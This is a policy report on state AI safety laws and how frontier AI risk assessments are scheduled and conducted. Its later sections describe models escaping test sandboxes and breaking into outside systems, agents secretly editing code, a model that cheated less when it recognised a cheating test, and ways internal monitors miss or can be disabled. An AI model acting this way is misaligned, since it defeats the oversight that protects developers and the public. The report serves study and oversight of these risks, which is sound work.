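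California's use of these numbers does not justify using them to decide when to halt a product. Halting a product used by millions of people costs far more than writing a report, so there is reason to require a greater or more certain harm first. But a blocking threshold that is too high may leave officials unable to act on information they already have, whereas a disclosure threshold that is too high deprives them of some information. Lowering the number alone would not answer most of the criticism, because the draft also requires the harm to be imminent and sets a demanding court procedure.

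### Protecting developers from lawsuits

Illinois bill SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would protect some developers from liability for harms that meet its threshold. It defines a critical harm as one that kills or seriously injures at least 100 people, or does $1 billion or more in damage to property rights, and that a frontier model caused or materially enabled in ways the bill lists. A developer would not be liable for such harm if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly, published and followed a safety protocol, and published a report when it released the model.

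Suppose a developer carelessly releases a model that helps a terrorist build a chemical weapon, but has met the bill's publication requirements. The bill leaves victims free to sue for negligence if the attack kills or seriously injures 99 people, but protects the developer from all such claims if it kills or seriously injures 100.

SB 3444 also has no single-incident condition. Leaving out that condition tends to help the public in a law that imposes duties, because separate harms can together count as a catastrophe. In SB 3444, it would help the developer, which could argue for counting the victims of several attacks together to reach 100.

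The bill would give companies a reason to publish protocols and follow them, and a clearer idea of what a disaster could cost them. However, it requires only a high-level summary of the developer's testing and safeguards, and nobody has to approve the quality of either. A developer with an existing protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing. Victims would lose their claims for ordinary carelessness in the disasters that harm the most people.

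Another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (HB 3506), takes the opposite approach to liability. It would let a court consider the quality of a developer's protocol, and how well the developer followed it, when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. These factors would be "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer could follow its protocol and still be found liable.

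### The reporting timetable

Some of SB 53's deadlines depend on the calendar, and others depend on releases or incidents. New York and Illinois have shortened the deadline for incident reports.

| Duty | Timing |
|---|---|
| Publish a report on a new or substantially modified model | By the time of deployment |
| Send the state a summary of internal-use assessments | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
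| Review the framework | At least once a year |
| Publish a material change to the framework, with reasons | Within 30 days |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois |
| Report an incident that poses an urgent danger | Within 24 hours in all three states |

In California, a developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, and may amend the report later. Urgent reports go to an authority appropriate to the danger, such as the police. In Illinois, incident reports go to both the emergency management agency and the Attorney General, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. Once the New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027, a developer covered by all three states' laws will in practice have 72 hours to investigate and write its first report.

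California's 24-hour rule applies only when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Suppose thieves steal a model's weights and the developer learns that they are preparing an attack. If nobody has yet been hurt, the theft is not a critical safety incident under the rule on weights. The 24-hour deadline may therefore never begin, and this part of the act would not require the developer to call the police.

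A developer can replace the three-month internal-use schedule with another "reasonable schedule" by informing the Office of Emergency Services in writing. The act does not define "reasonable", set a maximum interval or require the office's approval. Under New York's amended law, as Cooley describes it, the developer and the regulator must agree on any alternative schedule, so the regulator could refuse, for example, a yearly summary from a company whose models improve every month.

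HB 3506 would allow developers no alternative to publishing a risk report at least every 90 days. The report would have to assess whichever of the developer's models would pose the greatest risk without adequate safeguards, whether or not the developer had deployed it. The developer could omit that assessment if nothing had changed since the last period.

Each report would be published every three months and cover the period from 120 to 30 days before its submission. The 30-day delay gives a company time to check its findings and fix weaknesses before describing them, but the public would learn of a discovery one to four months after it was made.

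### How much AI improves between assessments

A three-month interval is short only if models change little in that time. If an ability doubles every *T* months, then between two assessments it grows by a factor of

2^(interval ÷ *T*)

With *T* = 4, the factor is 2^(3/4), or about 1.7, for a three-month interval and 2^(12/4), or 8, for a year.

The best-known estimate of *T* comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. It describes the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Researchers time skilled people on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, have the model attempt the same tasks, fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human completion time, and read off the time at which that chance is 50%.

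The hours in a two-hour horizon describe how difficult a task is for a person new to the project, not how long the model can work unattended. Models usually finish faster than people do. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

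METR's original chart showed the horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On November 20, 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some abilities continued to grow exponentially, so four months is a reasonable value for *T*. At that rate, a model family with a ten-hour horizon at one assessment would reach about 17 hours three months later and 80 hours, or two working weeks, after a year.

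Other estimates of the pace differ. Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, which implies a *T* of roughly seven months. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. If the time horizon's growth sped up by the same factor, a four-month doubling time would fall to two months.

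| Doubling time | Growth in three months | Growth in twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3 times | 3.3 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 8 times |
| 2 months | 2.8 times | 64 times |

The pace of growth matters much more for a yearly review than for a quarterly one. The fastest of these rates produces roughly twice as much growth as the slowest over three months, but almost twenty times as much over a year. California requires a developer to review its framework, which includes its testing methods, only once a year. A developer could follow this schedule and still assess its models each quarter with methods it chose when its models were an eighth as capable on this measure.

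Progress also comes in jumps. Cotra compares Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, two Anthropic models released two and a half months apart, whose estimated horizons were about five and 12 hours. That is an increase of 2.4 times. At a four-month doubling time, the increase would have been about 1.5 times. But the 95% confidence interval for the later model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true change could have been anywhere from negligible to thirteenfold. METR's test suite had few very long tasks at the time, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

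The doubling time is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times. A large systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that affects all models equally shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope. With a 10% error in a four-month doubling time, horizons would still grow by a factor of about 6.6 to 10 a year, so an annual assessment interval looks long either way. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which might bias the slope.

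These factors describe increases in task length, not in danger. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from tasks that take humans three minutes to tasks that take 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The tasks are also mostly technical ones that a computer can grade. In METR's newer tests of judgement, models designed evaluations, and METR staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. A model's ability to help with a biological weapon could therefore grow faster or slower than its time horizon. The calculation can still show how quickly an old test result may go out of date.

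### Calendar, release and event triggers

A calendar deadline applies whether or not anyone notices a change. It covers models that a company never releases, and officials can see when a summary is late. But it does not account for what happens between deadlines. A company might submit a summary on March 31 and complete a far more capable model on April 2, and the next summary would not be due until the end of June.

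Release triggers require an assessment just before the public gains access, when the results can still affect the decision to release. Companies that release models often must also assess them often. But a developer can improve a model in many small steps, and SB 53 requires a new report only for a "substantially modified" version. The company's framework must explain how it decides when a modification is substantial, so the company sets its own trigger. Release triggers also don't apply to models that the company keeps internal.

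An event trigger could require an assessment as soon as something relevant changes. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold of this kind for AI-accelerated research. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and if the increase plausibly comes from AI automating that research.

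It can be hard to tell when a company has met the threshold. In early November 2026, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen its unredacted report, concluded on November 6 that Anthropic had probably already crossed it. Four days later, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Outsiders could not easily check this, because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

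A legislature could tie new assessments to a measurement, such as a doubling of a model's time horizon. If the time horizon doubled every four months, this rule would require three assessments a year, fewer than the four already required by the quarterly schedule. It would require more than four only if the doubling time fell below three months; at two months, it would require six. A calendar deadline would still be useful as a minimum, since a company might measure late or a test might stop distinguishing between strong models.

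### Internal use and the cryptography discovery

Dangerous abilities can appear well before a release. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both made their discoveries while testing unreleased models. They told the US government before the public, named no algorithms, withheld their methods, and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

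A law that required assessments only at release would not yet have covered these models, which their developers might release months later or never. Meanwhile, employees can use the models, and a thief who obtained the weights or the research notes might learn how to exploit the weaknesses. A schedule of assessments for internal use is meant to cover this period.

SB 53's incident rules do not cover the discoveries either. On the public evidence, the discoveries injured nobody and involved no model deceiving its developer, so they match none of the four kinds of critical safety incident. The only remaining requirement is the internal-use summary, and a company that made such a discovery the day after submitting one might not have to submit the next for three months, or longer under an alternative schedule.

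Even then, the summary might not mention the discovery. California's definition covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. If a model finds a weakness and human hackers later exploit it, their attack may fall outside that part of the definition, however much damage it does. The company would have a clearer duty to include the discovery if it had assessed whether the model might exploit the weakness by itself, or do so after escaping control.

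SB 53 and HB 3506 also differ on confidentiality. Under SB 53, internal-use summaries go to officials who need to know their contents and are exempt from public records requests, which is appropriate for a flaw that criminals could exploit. HB 3506 would make its 90-day report public, with redactions for public safety and national security, and let the Attorney General inspect the full version. Outside experts could then check more of the company's reasoning, but the company would have to redact the most useful details of a cryptographic weakness. Neither reporting schedule would require a company to tell the government within days of discovering such a weakness.

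## What a periodic assessment should examine

A developer could meet these deadlines with a superficial assessment. AGORA's copy of SB 53 prescribes no test and no standard that a model must meet before release, so the developer chooses both the tests and the pass mark. A company whose framework promised only a short virology quiz could probably comply by giving its model the quiz and publishing a summary.

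Many AI companies commit to little in their safety frameworks that outsiders could check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The study scored written commitments, so a company with a low score may still test carefully. But stricter commitments were feasible, since a company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%.

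An assessment starts with a list of scenarios in which a model could contribute to a catastrophe. SB 53's three routes are a start, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) says that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. For each scenario, the assessor needs to know whether the model has the necessary abilities, how it tends to behave, and what would stop the harm.

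### Dangerous abilities

For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, an assessment should mainly examine how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. The most direct method is an uplift study, in which researchers give a harmless stand-in task to two groups of novices, one with the model and one with only an internet search engine. Specialists then grade the work without knowing which group produced it. If five of 50 people succeed with the search engine and seven of 50 with the model, the difference could easily be due to chance. If 30 of 50 succeed with the model, the developer can no longer rely on the difficulty of the work to stop novices. Written questions are cheaper, but a model that answers them correctly may still be poor at guiding a beginner through a practical problem.

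To measure cyberattack ability, evaluators build an imitation of a company's network and let the model try to break in. They record how far it gets, what the attempt costs and whether it finds new flaws or uses published ones. They should also record how much human help it needs, since whether SB 53 covers the attack can depend on this. Success is stronger evidence of ability when the network has active defenders.

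An accident can be more informative than a test. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* says the disclosure prompted the company to review its own tests. After such an event, a developer cannot reasonably assume that only simulated networks are at risk.

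Autonomous operation means pursuing a goal for a long time without help, including obtaining money or computing power and recovering from mistakes. Evaluators usually divide it into steps and test each in a closed environment. A model's failure at one step is only limited reassurance, because a human accomplice or the next model might supply the missing ability. If a model completes the whole sequence unaided, the developer can no longer argue that the model is unable to evade control, and must rely instead on monitoring and the model's tendencies.

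Ability in AI research is not among SB 53's routes, but it can speed up progress in all the other abilities and so make an assessment go out of date sooner. Anthropic measures it partly with CoBench, in which a model has to find the root causes of problems from the company's past work that its staff had already solved. Anthropic left out the problems that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, could reliably diagnose. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for its successor Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2.

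Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. A model with that score might still be unable to replace them, because the set contains only problems that someone had already noticed and that have known answers. Researchers also have to decide which problems deserve attention.

### Deception and exceeding instructions

Tests of tendencies examine what a model does when nobody has asked it to do harm. Researchers often place it in a simulated workplace, give it an ordinary job and create an opportunity or a reason to misbehave. In high-stakes simulations of this kind, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues found AI agents secretly changing code, helping users commit fraud and mislabelling transcripts to influence what happened later. These case studies show that models can behave this way, but not how often they do.

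Frequency matters because companies run models on an enormous scale. If a model misbehaves in none of *n* independent tests, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about

3 ÷ *n*

at 95% confidence. A thousand clean tests are therefore compatible with a rate of 0.3%. At a million tasks a day, that would mean 3,000 cases of misbehaviour daily. Even this limit holds only if the tests resemble the model's real work.

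An assessment should give more weight to more serious misbehaviour. Sabotaging the developer's safety research and hiding the evidence, for example, should count for more than often editing more files than a task required. The assessor should also find out whether the behaviour appears across many situations or only in one unusual setting.

Anthropic's definition of misalignment covers computations that a fully informed, reasonable person would consider unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or inconsistent with the model's published principles. Mowshowitz says the company's scenarios leave out honest mistakes and sloppy code, and objects that an agent pursuing an ordinary goal can do great harm without intending to. SB 53's provision on models evading control does not mention intent, so an assessment under that law should cover careless behaviour as well as misaligned behaviour.

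### Safeguards, security and internal use

Developers use several safeguards to stop customers from misusing a model. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) described plans for four layers: controls on who gets access, filters that screen prompts and answers in real time, slower monitoring for suspicious patterns, and a procedure for responding to jailbreaks. Assessors hire people to attack these layers and measure how long it takes to find a method that works on many dangerous questions. If an amateur could find one in an afternoon, the developer should assume that attackers can use the model's full ability.

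They also need to check how much traffic passes through the filters. The share of harmful requests that the filters stop is

coverage × catch rate

so a filter that catches 99% of harmful requests but screens only 90% of them stops about 89%. Attacks on the public product alone would not reveal the other 10%, which might come from contractors or from customers with special access.

Safeguards of this kind are useless once someone has copied the weights, because the thief can run the model without them. A security assessment should establish who can access the weights, whether one person could copy them alone, and whether professional attackers can break in when the company invites them to try. Anthropic's plans included approval by several people, temporary permissions, and fake weights as bait for intruders. In May 2025, the company excluded sophisticated insiders and those compromised by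 a state from the scope of ASL-3, the security standard it was then using. Meeting that standard therefore did not by itself show that a developer's weights were safe from a spy on its staff.

The company's own use creates different risks, because its AI agents may be able to change its code, its training data or the systems that monitor them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* presents a pilot assessment of one such risk, rogue deployment, in which agents run without the company's knowledge or control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. An assessment of internal use has to cover what agents can access and how reliably the company would notice misuse of that access.

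Anthropic's monitoring illustrates what assessors can measure. One model reads the outputs of most internal users. A second also reads the prompts, but only for a 25% sample of potentially impactful actions by agents in common coding tools. If each action were sampled independently, a single harmful action would escape the second monitor 75% of the time, and ten would all escape it about 6% of the time (0.75^10). An agent that knew which activity the system exempts could escape review much more often.

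Filtering out false alarms can also remove real ones. According to Mowshowitz, a later stage of Anthropic's monitoring system reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two kinds of test it also discarded most of the true cases. People then review about 50 agent runs a week. Anthropic disclosed that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring. When the company asked its models to guess the system's most important weaknesses, they did not mention these methods, which is reassuring only if the models were answering honestly.

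### Residual risk

The assessor then has to judge the risk that remains with all the safeguards in place. Multiplying the safeguards' failure rates is valid only if they fail independently. Suppose filters miss 5% of dangerous requests and account monitoring misses 10%. If the failures are independent, only 0.5% would get past both, but if the same disguise defeats both, as much as 5% could. Testing each safeguard separately does not show how often they fail together, so assessors should also attack the complete system.

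A developer needs a limit, set in advance, to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Every company that Stelling and colleagues examined scored below 25% for defining one, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". The researchers recommend pairing each key risk indicator with a required level of protection. For example, once novices reach a certain success rate in an uplift study, the filters must withstand a specified number of hours of expert attack. A developer can apply this rule without converting test results into estimates of deaths or financial damage.

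Several companies measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds to that already posed by competitors' models. A model that adds little would seem acceptable by this measure, even if the total risk were high. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could lead the whole industry to lower its standards. An assessment that reports both total and marginal risk would let readers see when the two lead to different conclusions.

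### Reassessing an unchanged model

A model can become more dangerous without any change to its weights. Imagine one that completes a certain cyberattack in 5% of attempts. In March, a user has to run each attempt by hand and usually gives up after the first. By September, someone has published a program that makes 50 attempts and checks which of them worked. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

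1 − (1 − 0.05)^50

or about 92%. Repeating the original test in September would still give a result of 5%. A repeat assessment should therefore include the old test, so that results remain comparable, and a new one with the best tools and prompts available to an attacker at the time.

Changes in access can have a similar effect. Connecting a model to a web browser or laboratory equipment lets it act on plans it could previously only describe, and a price cut may make thousands of attempts affordable. The assessor should ask what users can now do with the model that they could not do at the last assessment.

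Safeguards can also weaken without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractors used Anthropic's models for eleven months without the filters that block help with biological weapons, for a total of 133 million exchanges. Most of these exchanges were presumably ordinary work, so the figure measures exposure rather than misuse. Finding the gap required checking whether the filters were running, which no test of the models' biological knowledge would have done.

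Assessors can use incidents since the last assessment to correct its assumptions about who misuses a model and how. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyber operations and biological misuse. Only one case, of illicit distillation, involved Fable or Mythos, the company's most capable models. This is some evidence that safeguards on those models worked or that criminals found the weaker models sufficient, but misuse that the company failed to detect would not appear in the report.

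Outside defences also change, which may lower or raise the risk. If gene synthesis companies screen orders more strictly, a biological attack becomes harder to carry out. Software updates can make an attack method obsolete, but a newly discovered flaw in a common program can suddenly make an old model more useful to hackers.

### The European assessment cycle

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out the process in more detail than SB 53. The code is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to the most advanced models and describes a repeating cycle:

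1. **Identify.** The company always considers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. It also looks for others that its model might create.
2. **Analyse.** It gathers outside information, tests the model, works out how harm could occur, estimates the likelihood and severity, and monitors the model after release.
3. **Decide.** It compares the results with measurable risk tiers that it defined in advance, leaving a margin for error.
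4. **Mitigate.** If a risk is unacceptable, the company adds safeguards or restricts, delays or withdraws the model, and then assesses the risk again.
5. **Update.** It revises its conclusions when new evidence undermines them.

Companies define their own risk tiers under the code, as they define their own thresholds under California's SB 53. But the code requires signatories to decide whether each risk is acceptable and, unlike SB 53, prohibits them from proceeding if it is not.

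Signatories to the code reassess their framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it inadequate. They send the EU's AI Office a report on each model before release, and update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They must also update a report if something materially undermines its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The code's examples include new tools, more inference compute, changed uses, a serious incident or near miss, and better testing methods. If the company is making the change, it must finish the update before offering the changed model.

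The six-month rule exempts models whose abilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed. A company could therefore skip a scheduled report even if outside defences had weakened. The event-based rule covers that case in principle, but only if the company notices the event and considers it material, and Anthropic took eleven months to notice its missing filters.

The code refers to "systemic risk" and gives no casualty or damage figure. The AI Act defines the term as a risk that can spread at scale and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of a model's reach or because of its effects on things such as public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. An attack that killed 40 people would fall below California's threshold but could be part of a systemic risk in Europe, as could large-scale manipulation that injured nobody. This wider definition avoids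 arguments over whether an attack would kill 49 people or 51, but companies will find it harder to know which smaller harms they may leave out of an assessment.

### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's safety policy commits it to publishing a risk report every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The first report appeared in February 2026 and the second on August 14. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the second report covers the company's models as of July 15, including Model 2, which Anthropic does not plan to release.

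Anthropic assessed the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, automated AI research, and chemical or biological weapons, rating known and novel weapons separately. Two of the four ratings rose, but neither went above "low", according to a blog post about the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

| Risk | February rating | August rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Very low | Low | Incidents during cybersecurity tests |
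| Automated AI research | Low | Low, with less confidence | Models had outgrown the best tests |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low, later revised to low | Low | Eleven-month gap in the filters |

The misalignment section has the most formal argument, as *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains. Anthropic divided the risk into misalignment that it knows about, hidden misalignment that would affect a model's behaviour broadly, and hidden misalignment that would appear only in particular contexts. For each kind, it considered

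probability × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

and added the results. This formula is true by definition, so the conclusion depends on the evidence for each factor. Anthropic rated the risk in words, and Mowshowitz points out that there is no strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium".

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. In tests, they were bad at reasoning without revealing it in their written thoughts, at disguising their actions, and at misbehaving only when it was safe. Anthropic considered broad hidden misalignment very unlikely, based on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how it had trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. It was less confident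 about misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It expected monitoring and other safeguards to prevent most catastrophic outcomes from both this kind of misalignment and known misalignment.

Many of these claims depend on the first, because if a model can hide its reasoning, its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of safety and monitoring its reasoning is less useful. Anthropic acknowledged that its models might have stronger covert abilities than it believed. Mowshowitz accepts the first claim for the current models but doubts that the company would notice other problems in time, because it had overlooked its models' internet access in about 141,000 test runs. He also doubts that eight listed pathways to disaster, such as sabotaging safety research or stealing their own weights, can represent the dangers nobody has thought of. He is inclined to rate the risk "medium".

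To assess automated research, Anthropic interviewed staff and used CoBench and an index of general ability. Model 2 scored 12.5 percentage points higher than Mythos 5 on CoBench but only 1.5 points higher on the index, a gain equal to about a month of ordinary progress. Anthropic concluded that AI could not yet replace its research staff and had not doubled the pace of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

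The report's main chapters do not treat cyberattacks as a separate threat, although SB 53 includes them in its definition of catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz understands the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough but finds the omission odd. A developer can also cover cyberattacks in the documents for each new model. For example, Anthropic discussed cyber abilities when it released Claude Fable 5.1 in September. It also kept the "low" ratings for AI research and misalignment, and used the same biological safeguards as for Fable 5 while acknowledging some uncertainty about the biological risk.

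### Why tests can mislead

A low test score may reflect poor testing. Drawing out a model's full ability, which researchers call elicitation, takes time and skill. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or asking the model to reason step by step, though it thought the tests were unlikely to have substantially underestimated the model's ability. One round of tests had finished three days after its three-month deadline, and the company extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Frequent assessments can therefore leave staff less time to make each one thorough.

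A test also becomes less useful once a model solves nearly every task in it, because it can no longer show how much better the next model is. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had reached one of its thresholds for AI research, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic can write harder tests, but this takes time, and its models may soon solve nearly all of those too.

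Short tests can also miss behaviour that develops slowly. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists long-term goals, repeated interactions and conflicting instructions as conditions that brief tests may leave out. For example, an agent that behaves well for ten minutes may act differently after three days of failed attempts to finish a job.

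The hardest problem arises when models recognise a test. A model might then hide an ability, which evaluators call sandbagging, or behave better than usual. Mowshowitz describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by any means, including cheating, and then gave it a coding test called ImpossibleCode. The model cheated significantly less when the instructions presented the task as a test for cheating, and it often reasoned that the test called for honesty. The same change in wording made no significant difference to the model before this training.

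The experiment shows that a model can learn to cheat and then hide the habit from the test meant to detect it. In situations without a grader or a score, the model still looked fairly well behaved. Anthropic had trained this model to misbehave, so the experiment does not show that released models cheat in this way.

The opposite mistake, taking reality for a test, is also dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of outside organisations. The instructions told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models' safeguards against cyberattacks were off, as is standard in such tests.

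Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The models were following false information, so the incidents could be read as an honest misunderstanding, but on this account better information alone would not have made the models safe.

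The incidents also show that serious failures may be very rare. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. If each incident occurred in a single transcript, the rate was one in 47,000, and a random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had only about a 2% chance of including any of them. The search also missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The larger search is much stronger evidence, although it relied on one of Anthropic's own models to recognise misconduct by related models.

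If a model may suspect that it is being tested, evaluators can make simulations more realistic and check whether its behaviour changes when they tell it about the test. They can also deliberately train models to misbehave, as Anthropic did, and see whether their methods detect the misbehaviour. Anthropic plans to supplement behavioural tests with interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, which could reveal suspicions the model does not express. Reading a model's written reasoning is easier, but it becomes less reliable if training rewards or punishes the content of that reasoning, since the model may learn to leave out incriminating reasoning.

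Records of real work can provide evidence that an artificial test cannot. Anthropic tried Model 2 in parts of the company with stronger controls before using it widely. But the formal review before internal use was much shorter than a release review, and such reviews rely mostly or entirely on tests of earlier versions of the model. A periodic assessment can repeat those tests on the version employees are using and compare the results with several months of monitoring data.

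## How test results are turned into estimates of harm

An assessment produces test scores and monitoring data, but SB 53 defines a catastrophe by casualties and property damage. If a model breaks into a simulated company network in six of ten attempts, the damage criminals would do with it still depends on how many of them would use it, how often real defences would stop them and how much each successful attack would cost. Quantitative risk modelling estimates these quantities and combines them.

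### The expected-harm calculation

For one type of attack over one year, the basic formula is

expected harm = attempts × probability of success × harm per success

"Expected" means the average over many possible versions of the year, not the most likely outcome. To find what AI adds, the assessor subtracts the baseline, which is the same calculation for a world without AI:

added harm = expected harm with AI − expected harm without AI

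The assessor does this for each scenario and adds up the results.

Suppose criminals make 2,000 ransomware attempts a year on mid-sized companies, locking their files and demanding payment. If 2% of attempts succeed and each successful attack causes $20 million in damage, the expected harm is $800 million a year from 40 attacks. If a new AI model raises the success rate to 6%, the expected harm rises to $2.4 billion from 120 attacks. The model adds $1.6 billion a year in expected harm, although no single incident comes near California's $1 billion threshold.

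If the developer offers the model only to vetted customers and this cuts criminals' access by 90%, the added harm falls to $160 million. This assumes that harm falls in proportion to access. It would fall by less if the few criminals who got past the vetting were the most skilled.

The factors multiply, so an assessor cannot study them separately and add the effects. If the model also doubled the number of attempts to 4,000, the expected harm would be $4.8 billion, which is $4 billion above the baseline. Adding the separate effects would give an increase of only $2.4 billion, with $800 million from more attempts and $1.6 billion from the higher success rate.

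Harm per success has to be an average that includes rare disasters. If 99 of 100 successful attacks cost $1 million each and the other costs $10 billion, the average is about $101 million, and an assessor who used the typical cost of $1 million would miss about 99% of the harm.

An annual total also does not show whether a single incident might exceed the statutory threshold. Imagine attackers who try 20 times a year to disable a power grid, with a 1% chance of success and $5 billion in damage each time. The expected harm is $1 billion, less than half the $2.4 billion from ransomware. But the chance of at least one incident above California's threshold is

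1 − (1 − 0.01)^20

or about 18% a year, whereas the ransomware attacks never produce one. An assessment under SB 53 needs this probability as well as the expected harm.

### From a benchmark score to a probability

The hardest input to find is the change that AI makes. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a procedure for estimating it in six steps:

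1. Choose scenarios, each of which combines an attacker, a target and a method of attack. Standard lists of these for cyberattacks give 560 combinations, so the researchers keep a small set of plausible and representative ones.
2. Break each scenario into factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage and the damage from a successful attack.
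3. Estimate every factor without AI, using past incidents and expert review.
4. Choose a key risk indicator, a measurable quantity that stands in for a risk nobody can measure directly. This is usually a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if a model reached a given level on the indicator.
6. Combine the answers into a range of possible annual harm.

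In the fifth step, the experts look at one benchmark task and suppose that it is the hardest one a model can solve more than nine times out of ten. They then estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group with that model would be to succeed in writing a certain kind of malware. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, and the assessor draws a curve through the estimates. When a new model appears, the assessor can run the benchmark and read the probability off the curve without consulting the experts again.

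The experts first answer alone, then discuss their answers, and then revise them. For each factor, they give a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. One scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the specific danger, and few people understand both.

If an attack needs several stages, the assessor multiplies their probabilities. An attacker who has a 50% chance of getting into a network, a 40% chance of spreading through it and a 50% chance of locking the files has a 10% chance of succeeding overall. A model that raises the chance of spreading to 80% doubles the overall chance to 20%. If either of two routes would work, the assessor instead calculates the chance that at least one succeeds. For independent routes with chances of 30% and 20%, this is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or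 44%.

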